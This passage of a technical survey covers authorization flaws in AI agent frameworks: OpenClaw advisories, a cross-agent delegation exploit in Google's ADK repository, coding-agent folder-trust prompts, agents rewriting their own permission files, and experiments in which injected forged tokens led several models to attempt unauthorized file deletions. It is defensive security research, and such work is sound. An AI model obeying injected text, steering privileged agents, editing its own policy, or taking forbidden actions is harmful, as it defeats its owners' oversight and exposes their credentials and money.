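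Access problems, such as weak authentication and excessive permissions, were the largest group, with 184 labels or 35.3%. Exposure of sensitive information followed at 18.4%, and injection at 16.7%. The injection figure isn't comparable to the 2.3% of advisories about the model's context, because the injection group includes ordinary input validation failures as well as prompt injection, and one report can have several labels. The Reddit posts also include worries about what might happen, whereas an advisory normally describes a specific fault.

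Even so, both studies found more trouble with permissions and conventional code than with the model's reading of hostile text. The agreement is useful because the sources differ, though both concern the same project. Akhond and colleagues say they didn't confirm whether attackers could exploit the weaknesses they reported.

### Delegation between agents

Only one of the 470 advisories falls under communication between agents. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the low counts for newer components like this to their novelty rather than to an absence of risk. An agent that hands work to another agent creates the same opening as a chat page that hands an approval to an internal client.

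*Overlaying Governance* (2026) borrows its terms from contract law, where a delegator assigns a duty and a delegate performs it. Under full delegation, the delegate acts for the delegator without constraints. Scoped delegation limits the delegate to a subset of the delegator's permitted actions or resources, and a grant can also carry conditions, such as use in a single region. *DelegateGuard* (2026) argues that the underlying problem is a lack of such narrowing, which security engineers call attenuation, so that a subtask inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it too long.

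A sub-agent often can't tell who is behind its task, because the task arrives as text, usually where a user's message would appear. OpenClaw's messages between sessions had this problem before version 2026.2.13, and GitHub's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026) describes the result as a kind of confused deputy. PT Security's copy of the advisory warns developers not to treat a message's role as proof of authority. The receiving model is unlikely to catch the mistake, because developers don't generally train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

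A low-trust agent can therefore steer a privileged one. For example, the owner might split the mail assistant into a mail agent that reads messages from strangers but can't make payments, and a finance agent that can make payments but never reads mail. The stranger's invoice could lead the mail agent to write, "The owner wants Harlow paid at its new account today," and the finance agent would pay. Each agent would have used only its own tools, so a check on either agent's permissions would find nothing wrong.

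*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a variant in which an agent creates a sub-agent with permissions it lacks, then delegates the forbidden action to it. Some frameworks check the delegation as well as the final action. In a system Anthropic describes, for instance, sub-agents go through the same checks as the main agent, and a classifier can block a task when one agent delegates it to another.

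### The Google Agent Development Kit repository

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a set of tools for building agents. In June 2026 the security company Pillar reported a delegation problem in the GitHub repository where Google develops the Python version. The fault was in the repository's own automation, so it didn't necessarily affect agents that people had built with the kit.

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two groups of agents in the repository. A triage agent read pull requests, which are proposed code changes that anyone can submit, and added labels and comments. Other agents could review changes or follow more general instructions, but only when a trusted person asked them to in a comment. The automation enforced this by checking which account posted the comment.

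The triage agent posted its comments from an account with collaborator status, which the check accepted as trusted. An outsider could write a pull request that led the triage agent to post a request to the more privileged agents. That request would pass the check because it came from the triage agent's real account, even though the outsider had in effect chosen the words.

The privileged agents' token could edit other people's comments and approve proposed changes. An attacker might have used it to make a malicious change look as though people had already reviewed it. Google replied that a maintainer would still have had to merge the change. It hardened the repository but declined to pay a reward because the attack relied on deceiving the maintainer.

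A few days after the discovery, the repository gained two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed public issues, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account asked. The first again used the trusted account. The second had access to a Google Cloud key and a long-lived GitHub token, and a flaw in its command filter made these credentials easier to steal. The affected workflows had been removed by 2 July, and Google confirmed a fix on 21 July. Google rated the impact lower than the researchers did because code went through another internal review before reaching the product.

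The evidence is a little weaker than Pillar's claim that this is the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. Another researcher had already made the live triage agent post text of their choosing, but Lisichkin demonstrated the step from one agent to the next in a replica. He reports no case of an attacker completing it in Google's repository. The demonstration is still convincing because the check accepted any comment from a collaborator account, and the triage agent had such an account.

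Lisichkin recommends giving agents their own narrowly limited identities instead of accounts meant for people. With such an identity, the triage agent could still have labelled pull requests, but the check would have rejected its request to the other agents.

### Carrying the original principal along

The general fix is to keep the original principal attached to a request and limit each delegate to the rights it shares with that principal. In CVE-2026-28473, the bookkeeper's client has {write}, while the internal client has at least {write, approvals}. Their intersection is {write}, so under this rule the internal client couldn't approve a command on the bookkeeper's behalf.

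Delegation between agents also needs a limit for the task. Suppose the owner asks the mail agent to summarize the invoices in the inbox and check which ones are already paid. The relevant sets are:

- the owner's rights, U = {`read_mail`, `send_mail`, `read_ledger`, `send_money`};
- the rights for this task, G = {`read_mail`, `read_ledger`};
- the mail agent's tools, M = {`read_mail`, `send_mail`};
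- the finance agent's tools, F = {`read_ledger`, `send_money`}.

The authority behind the task is A = U ∩ G = {`read_mail`, `read_ledger`}. The mail agent can use A ∩ M = {`read_mail`}, and the finance agent can use A ∩ F = {`read_ledger`}. If the stranger's email leads the mail agent to request a payment, the framework refuses because the task doesn't include the right to make payments, even though the finance agent has a tool for it. The same check would stop the payment in the example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, where the finance agent never received the read-only limit.

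If the framework also limited the finance agent to the mail agent's tools, the intersection A ∩ M ∩ F would be empty, and the finance agent couldn't check the ledger. Agents usually delegate because the other agent has tools they lack, so the mail agent should be able to pass on the right to read the ledger without having the tool itself.

For a longer chain, let A₀ be the original principal's authority for the task, Gₖ the rights that the delegator includes at step k, and Dₖ the tools of the agent that receives the work. Then

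Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ ∩ Gₖ, and the agent at step k may use Aₖ ∩ Dₖ.

Authority can shrink from one agent to the next but can't grow, as long as the framework calculates Aₖ outside the model. *Delegation Without Trust* goes further and requires cryptographic evidence linking the authority at every step to a grant by a person. Such evidence seems most useful when agents run on different organizations' systems. Within one framework, a protected record might be enough.

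Permissions are often more complicated than lists of tools. One rule might allow payments up to £500 and another might allow payments to Harlow. Their intersection is payments to Harlow up to £500, which the framework can work out only if it can interpret both limits. *Overlaying Governance* notes that narrowing requires ordering scopes by meaning, so that the system can determine when one contains another.

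Permissions can also change while an agent is working. If the owner withdraws `send_money` after the finance agent starts a batch of payments, a permission set calculated at the start is out of date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore says that a permission change must interrupt agents already at work. It also warns that delegates can keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them.

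Choosing the original principal can also be difficult. In the ADK repository, an outsider started the triage run by opening a pull request. Outsiders normally can't add labels, so limiting the agent to the outsider's rights would have stopped it from doing its job. The maintainers would have to explicitly authorize labelling and commenting for these runs, without including the right to start other agents.

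The intersection is only as narrow as the task's rights. If the owner asks the assistant to pay all invoices due this week, A includes `send_money`, and the rule doesn't distinguish the stranger's account from Harlow's real one. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) argues that organizations can't reissue access policies for every task, so an agent's technical permissions remain broader than its assignment. It studies agents that share infrastructure, each with a written record of its responsibilities. One agent can take a shared slot from another by raising the severity of its own incident. Changing the severity is part of its assignment, so even a perfectly enforced intersection would allow it.

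### How far OpenClaw's record generalizes

OpenClaw drew unusual attention, gaining more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026, before it had a mature process for handling security reports. Researchers filed the second wave of advisories while the developers were still merging fixes for the first. A less popular framework could have the same faults and far fewer advisories, so the count of 470 is weak evidence that OpenClaw is less safe than its competitors. The count also comes without a comparable figure for any other framework.

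The split by component is also unstable. Between February and April, the share for command policy fell from 24.2% to 16.4%, while that for messaging channels rose from 18.4% to 25.3%. Some of this may reflect changes in the software, but researchers had probably also moved on to different parts of it. A coding agent without messaging adapters couldn't have most of the channel faults.

OpenClaw's intended use makes comparison harder still. Miggo quotes the project's position that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one trusted operator, and that people who don't trust each other shouldn't share a gateway. Many of the faults in this section matter only when someone ignores this advice or deliberately gives clients different scopes. In a framework built for a company with hundreds of users, separating callers would be a basic requirement. The same fault could do more damage there, but the developers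 might also have designed the separation more carefully from the start.

The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for the numbers. Tymshare's compiler, OpenClaw's approval command and Google's triage agent all used their own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it, although the three systems share little code or design. Such faults continued to appear in OpenClaw after the period covered by the 470 advisories. In July 2026, GitLab's *OpenClaw's Slack plugin approvals used the exec approver gate for plugin actions* (2026) reported that a Slack user with permission to approve commands could also approve plugin actions. Developers of other frameworks have good reason to test every route to a privileged action, but they can't predict from OpenClaw's record how many faults they will find.

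## How project files and settings change what an agent may do

Agent frameworks usually keep their permissions in ordinary text files. Suppose the mail assistant reads its payment rules from such a file, and one rule lets it pay Harlow's usual account without asking. If the assistant can also edit the file, the stranger can send an email asking it to add the new account to that rule. Once the account is added, the gate will allow the payment.

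Many frameworks also have a file that lists helper programs and the command that starts each one. These helpers, also known as MCP servers, usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents extra tools. Hooks are commands that the framework runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Instruction files can only steer the model, by adding to what it reads at the start of every task. But helpers and hooks start without any tool call, so a gate that checks tool calls isn't triggered when they start.

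Coding agents often read these files from the project they are working on. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* presents this as a feature of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that lets a team keep its permission settings in version control and share them with every developer. But a stranger's repository can contain the same kinds of files. If the framework obeys them, the stranger gains authority on the developer's machine that the developer may not have meant to grant.

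### What one yes activates

When a user first opens a folder, coding agents ask whether the user trusts it. *TrustFall*, a report by Utevsky that the security company Adversa AI published in May 2026, examined this prompt in four command-line agents. In all four, answering yes starts the helper programs that the project defines. Yes is preselected, so the user only has to press Enter.

A helper program runs with the user's full rights and without a sandbox, so it can read files outside the project folder, including access keys and the source code of other projects. It can do this before the model produces any output. In Claude Code, a repository needs only two files to run a helper, one that defines it and one that approves it, so whoever adds the helper can also approve it. A project can also contain rules that allow particular tool calls, but these take effect only if the model makes the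 call.

The four prompts differ in what they tell the user:

| Agent | Mentions helper programs? | Lists them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code gave users more information in its trust prompt. It warned that the project's helper file could run code and offered a third option to trust the folder with helpers disabled. The newer prompt asks whether the user created or trusts the project and says Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". The word "here" understates the access of a helper program, which can reach beyond the project folder.

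Utevsky also notes that Claude Code treats a comparable setting more strictly. If a project tries to turn on `bypassPermissions`, a mode in which the agent's tools run without asking, the user sees a second warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. The settings that approve helpers trigger no second warning, although a helper needs no action by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning is an additional layer of defence on one of them. That may explain the difference, but a user who presses Enter still isn't told about the risk from helpers.

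### Whether trusting a folder settles the matter

Anthropic declined the TrustFall report. It holds that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's full configuration, and that the boundary is working as designed if the configuration then starts something. The company does fix faults that occur before the user answers the trust prompt. For example, in October 2025 it patched a bug that let Claude Code start helpers before the prompt appeared, and in March 2026 it patched one that let a project's settings skip the prompt.

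This boundary is coherent, since developers run code from repositories all the time and a framework can't determine whether a project's author is honest. But Gal Weizman of Forever Security found that local files in trusted projects could read the rest of the disk through the browsers built into several coding tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined his reports, citing the trust prompt. Weizman replied that the prompt gives no protection because an agent is unusable in a project its user hasn't trusted, so everyone accepts.

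Weizman's "everyone" is an impression unsupported by a measured rate, and tools can remain usable when the user doesn't trust the folder. Claude Code used to offer a third choice that let people work without the project's helpers. Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a restricted mode for untrusted folders. According to Kiro's *Permissions*, the editor then ignores the project's helpers and instruction files and asks before every shell command, even one that a saved rule allows. This makes work slower but still possible. Kiro's command-line version is closer to Weizman's description, since a user who declines to trust the folder can only exit.

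Vendors also differ on whether their responsibility ends once the user trusts a folder. AWS's *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) treats a Kiro fault as a vulnerability even though it works only after the user has done so. The comparison with TrustFall is inexact because the Kiro fault allowed the name of a colour theme to run code, which theme names are not meant to do, whereas a helper list is meant to start programs.

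### Build servers have nobody to ask

Anthropic's argument is hardest to apply to continuous integration, where a server automatically builds and tests each proposed change to a project. Agents on these servers run in headless mode, without a terminal or a person to answer questions. Anthropic's official GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code on such servers, never displays the trust prompt and automatically enables the project's helpers. Utevsky showed in a test repository that a helper started this way could send out the server's environment variables, including a planted secret.

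On a public project, a stranger can propose a change that adds a helper. If the server runs the agent on that change, the helper can reach whatever credentials the server holds. Consent to the project's configuration can't justify this, because nobody has consented to the stranger's version. At most, the maintainers consented to running the agent on outside contributions, and they may not have known what that included. Utevsky advises running the agent only on reviewed changes and keeping production credentials off the server.

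### Settings that the agent can edit

In the cases above, the dangerous file came from the repository. An agent influenced by a web page or an email can also write the file itself after the user has trusted the folder.

OpenClaw's `gateway` tool, available only to runs with the owner's rights, lets the agent change the framework's configuration. A guard checked each proposed change against a list of protected settings that the developers maintained by hand. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the entry for GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, developers added new settings without adding them to the list, so the agent could change settings that affected how commands ran, where credentials went and what policy applied to the operator. The changes could survive a restart.

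OpenClaw's guard used to keep a list of protected settings and let the agent change any others. When a release added new settings, the agent could change any that nobody had added to the list. Version 2026.4.23 replaced this list with one of settings that the agent may change, and the guard now rejects every other change. The agent therefore cannot change a new setting unless someone adds it to the new list. The old guard failed in the same way as OpenClaw's owner downgrade, which missed kinds of event that nobody had listed.

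Set A contains a few prompt and model settings, and some that control when the agent responds to mentions. An attacker might still use a prompt setting to carry an instruction into later sessions, but any tool calls it led to would have to pass the gate.

OpenClaw's advisory rates the fault as high severity, although the agent can reach the tool only in an owner's run. The advisory's reason is that the AI model isn't a trusted principal under OpenClaw's security model, even in such a run.

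Before version 0.11, Kiro's file-writing tool did not sufficiently restrict access to paths that can lead to code execution, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026). One such path was `.vscode/tasks.json`, a project file with commands that the editor can run when someone opens the folder. Outside text could lead the agent to write a command there without anyone's approval, and the editor would run it with the developer's rights the next time they opened the project.

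*When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Cymulate found the fault. The user had to trust the folder before the editor would run its tasks. But that decision covered the folder as it was at the time, and later changes raised no alert, even if the agent made them. Version 0.11 asks for approval before the agent writes to such paths.

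*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) reports a separate fault in Kiro. The agent could rewrite Kiro's list of helper programs without approval, and Kiro then started whatever programs the list contained. Kiro sometimes displayed a warning asking the user to approve the change, but it loaded the new list regardless of the answer. In Fishbein's tests, hidden text on a web page triggered the fault within one or two attempts. AWS fixed the fault but did not issue a CVE number.

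AWS had dealt with a similar problem in 2025. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes how, when Kiro was released that year, the agent could add commands to its own allow rules and programs to its own helper list. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a version released that August fixed this, but it required confirmation only in Supervised mode. Fishbein notes that the other mode, Autopilot, was the default for trusted folders, which probably explains why the helper list was still exposed in early 2026. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports the same two weaknesses in another coding agent, whose developers have since fixed them.

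### An agent must not write its own policy

These cases all break one rule, which follows from Anderson's requirement that nothing may tamper with a reference monitor. Let F be everything that determines what the gate allows or what code the framework starts by itself. Let W be everything the agent can change without a person's approval. Then

W ∩ F = ∅.

Making W small is fairly easy, but working out what belongs in F is harder. F includes allow rules, helper lists, hooks and the record of which folders the user trusts. In Kiro, it also included a task file inherited from VS Code, the Microsoft editor Kiro builds on. If a hook runs a script from the project, the script also belongs in F, because the agent can change what the hook does by editing the script.

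Even a file's name can change what an agent may do. On Windows, Kalendarov and colleagues found that Cursor CLI looked for one of its supporting programs in the project folder before the system folders. The agent could write a program with that name into the project without approval, and Cursor CLI would later run it. Cursor closed the report on the grounds that an attacker had no way to deliver the malicious program, although the agent's own file tool could write it into the project.

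W includes every file that any of the agent's tools can write. If the file tool blocks edits to the policy but a shell command can overwrite it, the policy is still in W. A framework has to apply the restriction to every tool that can write, or use a sandbox that keeps them all from reaching the file.

### A restriction that Gemini CLI ignored

Even an intact policy has no effect if the framework doesn't check it. Google's advisory for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, describes a fault of this kind and a folder-trust fault. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) rates the pair 10.0, the maximum severity, though the impact is limited to headless use.

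The first fault was that Gemini CLI automatically trusted any folder in headless mode. It loaded settings and environment variables from the project, and a malicious project could use these to run code on the server.

The second fault involved `--yolo`, a mode that runs tool calls without asking for approval. Operators could still write allow rules to limit which commands the agent ran, and Google recommended a strict list for servers that process text from strangers. But in `--yolo` mode, Gemini CLI ignored the part of each rule that named specific commands. A rule written to permit only `echo`, which prints text, therefore permitted every command, even though the rule was correct and nobody had altered it.

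Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated the attack with the configuration that Google's own documentation recommended. Google credits him and one other researcher, Lisichkin, who found the delegation fault in Google's ADK repository. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged argues that frameworks should check trust again each time they use something, because an earlier decision may no longer hold. In Gemini CLI, that means checking the allow rules immediately before a command runs, whatever mode the agent is in.

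Version 0.39.1 does this and also changes how Gemini CLI treats headless runs, where no person is present. Earlier versions treated these runs as trusted because nobody could object. Now Gemini CLI doesn't load a project's settings until someone has explicitly trusted the folder, usually by setting a variable in the server's workflow.

The change makes the decision visible, but it doesn't make every contribution safe. The workflow's maintainer sets the variable once, and it then applies to every change the server processes. For workflows that handle untrusted input, Google advises hardening the workflow and then setting the same variable, so security depends on how well the maintainer hardens it.

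Existing users also had to adjust their pipelines. Those that relied on automatic trust stopped loading their project settings, and Google warned that others might fail silently if their allow rules were too narrow for the task. For example, a review bot might stop running one of its checks without reporting an error. Failing closed is safer here, but it would be better if the bot also reported what it refused.

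Claude Code has a similar mode, `bypassPermissions`. Claude Code normally asks before changing its own settings folder or the folder where Git keeps a project's history. Anthropic says the mode skips these prompts too, and recommends it only in isolated environments. A user who turns off prompts may only want fewer interruptions, but if the same setting also removes the protection on the policy, the agent can edit the policy and make a temporary choice permanent.

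### What the repairs cost

OpenClaw has the narrowest repair, which lets the agent change only named settings. This protects new settings by default, without relying on anyone to notice them, but the owner has to make every other change by hand, including harmless ones. Kiro now applies an even stricter rule to its permission files and helper list, which the agent can't write to under any setting.

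Another fix is to keep the policy outside the project. Kiro stores each project's permissions and the user's trust decision in the user's home folder, so a cloned repository can't supply its own. Utevsky proposes a similar change for the Claude Code settings that approve helpers and tool calls. Claude Code would have to ignore these settings in every file inside the project, because it also reads a "local" settings file there that takes precedence over the shared one, and a malicious repository can include both.

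The drawback is that teams can no longer distribute these permissions along with the code. Each developer has to opt in separately, or an administrator has to do it for them. Moving the file is also not enough by itself. In Fishbein's case, the helper list was already in the user's home folder, but the agent could write to it there.

On a build server, where a permissions file is stored may matter less than what it allows. For pipelines that used to trust all tools, Kiro suggests a permissions file outside the repository with a single rule that allows every capability. A stranger who submits a change to the repository can't edit that file, but has little need to because the rule already lets the agent use every capability.

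Administrators can also set rules for Kiro in a location that ordinary users can't write to. These rules can deny an action or require a prompt, but can never allow anything, so an error in them can't give the agent new rights. If the file is malformed, Kiro refuses all tool calls until someone repairs it, so a misplaced comma could stop all of a company's agents. If a rule names a capability that Kiro doesn't recognize, Kiro skips the rule with a warning. This lets newer policies work on older versions, but it also means that a misspelt name could leave a restriction switched off.

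Such a lock works only if ordinary users cannot create or change the file that sets it. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) found in *CVE-2026-35603* that four agents on Windows read machine-wide settings from a location where any user could create them. One user could set policy for everyone on the machine, including administrators. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, that user could also turn off the sandbox and all approval prompts. Anthropic moved its file to a protected folder and warned customers in advance because the move would break existing installations. Cursor, OpenAI and Google had not fixed the problem in their agents by June 2026.

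Perhaps few organizations use these locks. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security in *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that his company hadn't often seen secure managed settings. That is one firm's experience, but it is plausible because someone has to understand the settings well enough to choose them. A lock also prevents developers from making an exception when the rule is wrong for their project.

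The remaining repair is to ask the user again when a trusted file is about to change. Kiro does this for files that users may reasonably want the agent to edit, such as editor tasks and hooks. Outside its managed cloud sandbox, no allow rule removes the prompt. Prompts interrupt users, and Kiro has added many of them. According to Kiro's *What's new in 1.0*, the agent can by default read project files and run read-only Git commands, but must ask before doing anything else. Users who had lists of trusted commands must translate them into the new rules, and some may write broad allow rules to avoid being asked. A prompt also can't help if it names a different file from the one that will change.

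Asking before the agent writes also misses changes that arrive through a repository update. Kiro's command-line version stores trust once per folder, so if a later update adds a helper, the old decision presumably still covers it. Utevsky's proposal to approve each new helper by name would catch the added helper, but not a different command under a name the user had already approved. A framework could catch both by storing a fingerprint of each configuration file when the user approves it and asking again whenever the fingerprint differs. Every legitimate update to these files would then also trigger a prompt. Nobody could answer it on a build server, so the framework would have to refuse the new configuration until a maintainer had reviewed it.

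## Gates that apply fixed rules to each tool call

Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach only helps if the framework applies the right rule to each call. The simplest gates use fixed rules written in advance. Ordinary code checks each proposed tool call against them, so the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same decision.

### The decision function and rule order

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, write the gate's decision function with the policy as a separate input:

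D(tool, arguments, state, policy) ∈ {allow, ask, deny}.

Each policy rule has an answer and three conditions, which cover the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the run. A rule matches a call if all three hold.

Several rules can match the same call, so the result also depends on how the gate combines them. Suppose the owner asks the mail assistant only to summarize this week's invoices, and the framework therefore forbids payments during this task. The owner also has a standing rule that lets the assistant pay up to £500 without asking. The stranger's email leads the model to propose `send_money` with the new account and £450, and the policy contains four rules:

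| Layer | Rule | Matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard denial | Never pay more than £5,000 | No | |
| Task limit | Make no payments during this task | Yes | Deny |
| Owner's rule | Pay up to £500 without asking | Yes | Allow |
| Default | Ask, if no other rule matches | No | |

If the gate checks the layers from top to bottom and stops at the first match, it reaches the task limit and refuses the payment. If it checks the owner's rules before the task limits, it reaches the £500 rule first, and the framework pays the stranger. Each rule is sensible on its own, but the order in which the gate checks them determines whether the payment goes through.

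A gate can avoid this problem by finding every rule that matches and applying the strictest. It then blocks the payment whatever order the rules are in. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes a version of this for the framework's tool lists, where a denial always wins. But owners then can't write exceptions. Someone who denies all payments to new accounts can't add a rule that allows one new account they have confirmed by phone, and has to rewrite the denial instead.

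Agentao, Jin and colleagues' framework, combines the two methods. It first refuses anything on a built-in list of unsafe actions, then any call that would change something during a read-only run, and then any call that matches the task's own denials. None of these steps can allow a call, so a broad allow rule can't override a task limit. Agentao then checks the host application's rules and the current mode's rules and applies the first match, so an exception works if it comes before the general rule.

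### Why the gate has to be outside the model

If the owner writes "never pay a new account without asking" in the agent's standing instructions, the model reads this rule in the same text as the stranger's email and has to decide which to follow. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* compares this kind of rule with a check in code. The paper first appeared in August 2026, and an October version corrects several of its claims.

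Its experiments used file deletion instead of payments. A permission token is a signed record that names an action, a scope and an expiry time, and only software with the secret key can create one. The agent's instructions required a token, and the software that runs the tools checked for one separately. The test then placed a forged record in the agent's input. Each model had 316 to 450 trials per condition.

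| Model | Attempted deletion without a token | Executed without a token |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The attempts show how the models behaved. The check refuses every call without a valid token, so the zeros for execution show only that it worked as programmed, a result the paper calls true by construction. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted the deletion, so the check had nothing to stop. The other three models could still delete files in about 98% of trials when they had permission.

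A later test let the models delete real files in a sandbox. In 150 trials without a token, they tried 123 times, across 105 of the trials, and never succeeded. Three other calls in the sandbox were to a code-execution tool that the gate didn't cover. The sandbox didn't run them, but a real framework might have, since a gate can block only calls to the tools it checks.

The attempt rates depend heavily on the attack, but a fixed check would have refused all these deletion calls. GPT-5.5 never attempted the deletion in 119 trials where the forged record had official-looking headings, but did so in 84% of 150 trials where the record was a calm, routine request. Under the same conditions, GPT-4.1 attempted the deletion in 1 of 126 trials on one server and 16 of 74 on another.

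A gate can also reach zero successful attacks by refusing too much. In another of the paper's tests, full enforcement reduced successful attacks from 18.5% to zero but also blocked every harmless privileged request that came from a user or a tool.

Even a gate outside the model can depend on the model's judgement. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a support agent may send a reply automatically if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. The model supplies this number, so a customer message that makes the model confident can also get past the rule. A similar rule for `send_money` would offer little protection against a convincing invoice.

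### Rules on arguments

Progent, the system in *Programmable Privilege Control for LLM Agents*, checks the name and arguments of each tool call against rules. A rule might allow `send_money` only when the recipient is a particular account. The check is deterministic, but in Progent's automatic version, a language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and updates them as the task proceeds.

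*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports Progent's published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. Hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to zero. Automatically written rules reduced it to 1.0%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 79.4% to 76.3%.

Yu and colleagues also ran the automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with NOMOS, their own gate:

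| | No gate | Progent | NOMOS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Successful attacks | 46.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 79.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |

The comparison comes from the developers of the competing system and covers only 16 user tasks. The difference between the two gates in tasks completed isn't statistically significant. AgentDojo has no written banking policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote the one that NOMOS enforced and revised it after seeing how it affected harmless tasks.

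Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent occurred in two tasks, where the user asked the agent to pay a bill from a file or to pay the bill "like last month". Neither request named the recipient's account, so a rule derived from the request couldn't specify which account to allow. NOMOS checked where the account number came from and allowed only payees whom the user had named or paid before. This blocked payments to the attacker, but also to the real company that had sent the bill in the file.

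The same problem arises when the owner of the mail assistant types "pay whatever is due". The request doesn't name any accounts, so a rule limiting who can be paid has to come from somewhere else, such as a list of existing suppliers.

### OpenClaw's separate controls

OpenClaw divides permission among several controls. The sandbox setting determines where tools run, and the tool policy determines which tools the agent has. Elevated execution lets permitted senders run shell commands on the host machine instead of in the sandbox.

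Elevated execution can't restore a tool that the tool policy denies or bypass a sandbox that OpenClaw requires for a user's role. But the tool policy matches only tool names. If it denies the file-writing tool and allows shell commands, the agent can still write files through the shell. To make the agent read-only, its owner has to deny the shell too or use a sandbox that blocks writes to the files.

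Commands on a real host have another check, which OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes. It has five modes:

- `deny` blocks every command.
- `allowlist` runs only commands that match an allow rule.
- `ask` asks a person about the rest.
- `auto` first sends eligible commands to a reviewer, which can allow or deny them or pass them to a person.
- `full` runs commands without the usual prompts.

Both the framework's configuration and a policy stored on the host can restrict commands. With some exceptions, the stricter one applies.

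An allow rule can name a program and also limit its arguments, such as by letting Python run only `safe.py`. But if another rule allows Python without mentioning arguments, a call to run a different script matches that broader rule and goes ahead. The owner may believe the narrow rule still limits Python to `safe.py`. This mistake is harder to notice than a single wrong rule because it comes from the combination of the two.

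### Why matching command text fails

A shell command, unlike a payment call, has no fixed fields for a rule to check. Its effect depends on the shell, the installed programs and settings that may not appear in the command.

If the owner forbids the agent to delete files and the gate searches each command for the name of the usual deletion program, the agent could still delete them by laying out the command differently, using another program with the same function, or changing a setting that alters what a harmless-looking program does. A rule that looks for a particular option may miss a shortened form that the program also accepts. A list of forbidden commands has to anticipate every variation. An allowlist avoids much of this, but it fails in a similar way if an approved program can start others.

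Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the concentration of advisories in OpenClaw's command policy, 77 by April 2026, to the assumption that the code could identify a command by analysing its text. Attackers could break this assumption in several independent ways, so blocking one left the others open.

File paths cause similar trouble. In one test in the permission-token study, the token allowed deletions in a single folder, but that folder contained a link to another one. The models made 34 attempts to delete files through the link. A check that compared only the text approved all 34 because each path started with the permitted folder's path, while a check that followed the link first refused them all. With only the text check, the framework would have deleted files outside the permitted folder in 28 of 36 trials.

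A framework can instead replace shell commands with tools that take structured arguments. The gate can check the path in `delete_file(path)` against its rules much more easily than it can interpret a script, although it still has to follow symbolic links. This suits the mail assistant, which has little need for a shell. It suits a coding agent less well, because a coding agent often has to combine programs in ways that no existing tool covers.

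Before checking a command, the framework can also work out which program it would start. OpenClaw now finds the actual program file and checks again just before launch that the file hasn't changed. If a line contains several commands, each must match an allow rule. According to OpenClaw, the framework refuses command forms that it can't tie to specific programs and files.

This establishes which program will run, but not everything the program will do. Programs such as Python can run code that the agent includes in the command. OpenClaw can require approval for commands it recognizes as doing this, but that setting is off by default.

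A sandbox restricts what a command can reach, however the agent writes it. OpenClaw relies on the sandbox to restrict side effects. Docker similarly describes its agent's restricted mode as an extra layer of defence, not a security boundary, and recommends a sandbox for real isolation.

A sandbox's protection also depends on its settings. In OpenClaw, any host folder the owner connects to the sandbox is writable unless the owner marks it read-only. If the assistant has to contact the bank to pay suppliers, the sandbox must allow that connection and can't separate wanted payments from unwanted ones, so the gate must still approve or reject the recipient.

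### Four hand-written gates for an airline

Customer service is a good test of fixed rules because companies have written policies that an agent can break. The benchmark τ²-bench simulates this work, with a language model playing the customer. The agent being tested has a company policy and tools that change a database, and the benchmark then checks whether the database is correct.

In the benchmark's airline tasks, the tools carry out any properly formed request, even one the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of the failures observed with a small model left the database wrong without producing an error. For example, the agent could cancel a ticket against the rules and report success.

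Four gates, written in ordinary code, each read the database before a change and either allow the call or reject it with a reason, so the agent can try something else. The gates cover ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read.

The main test used gpt-4o-mini on 50 tasks, with five trials per task. With the gates, successful trials rose from 74 of 250 (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%), and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 4 to 21 percentage points. A repeat with 15 new trials per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five trials on 26% of tasks with the gates, compared with 8% without them.

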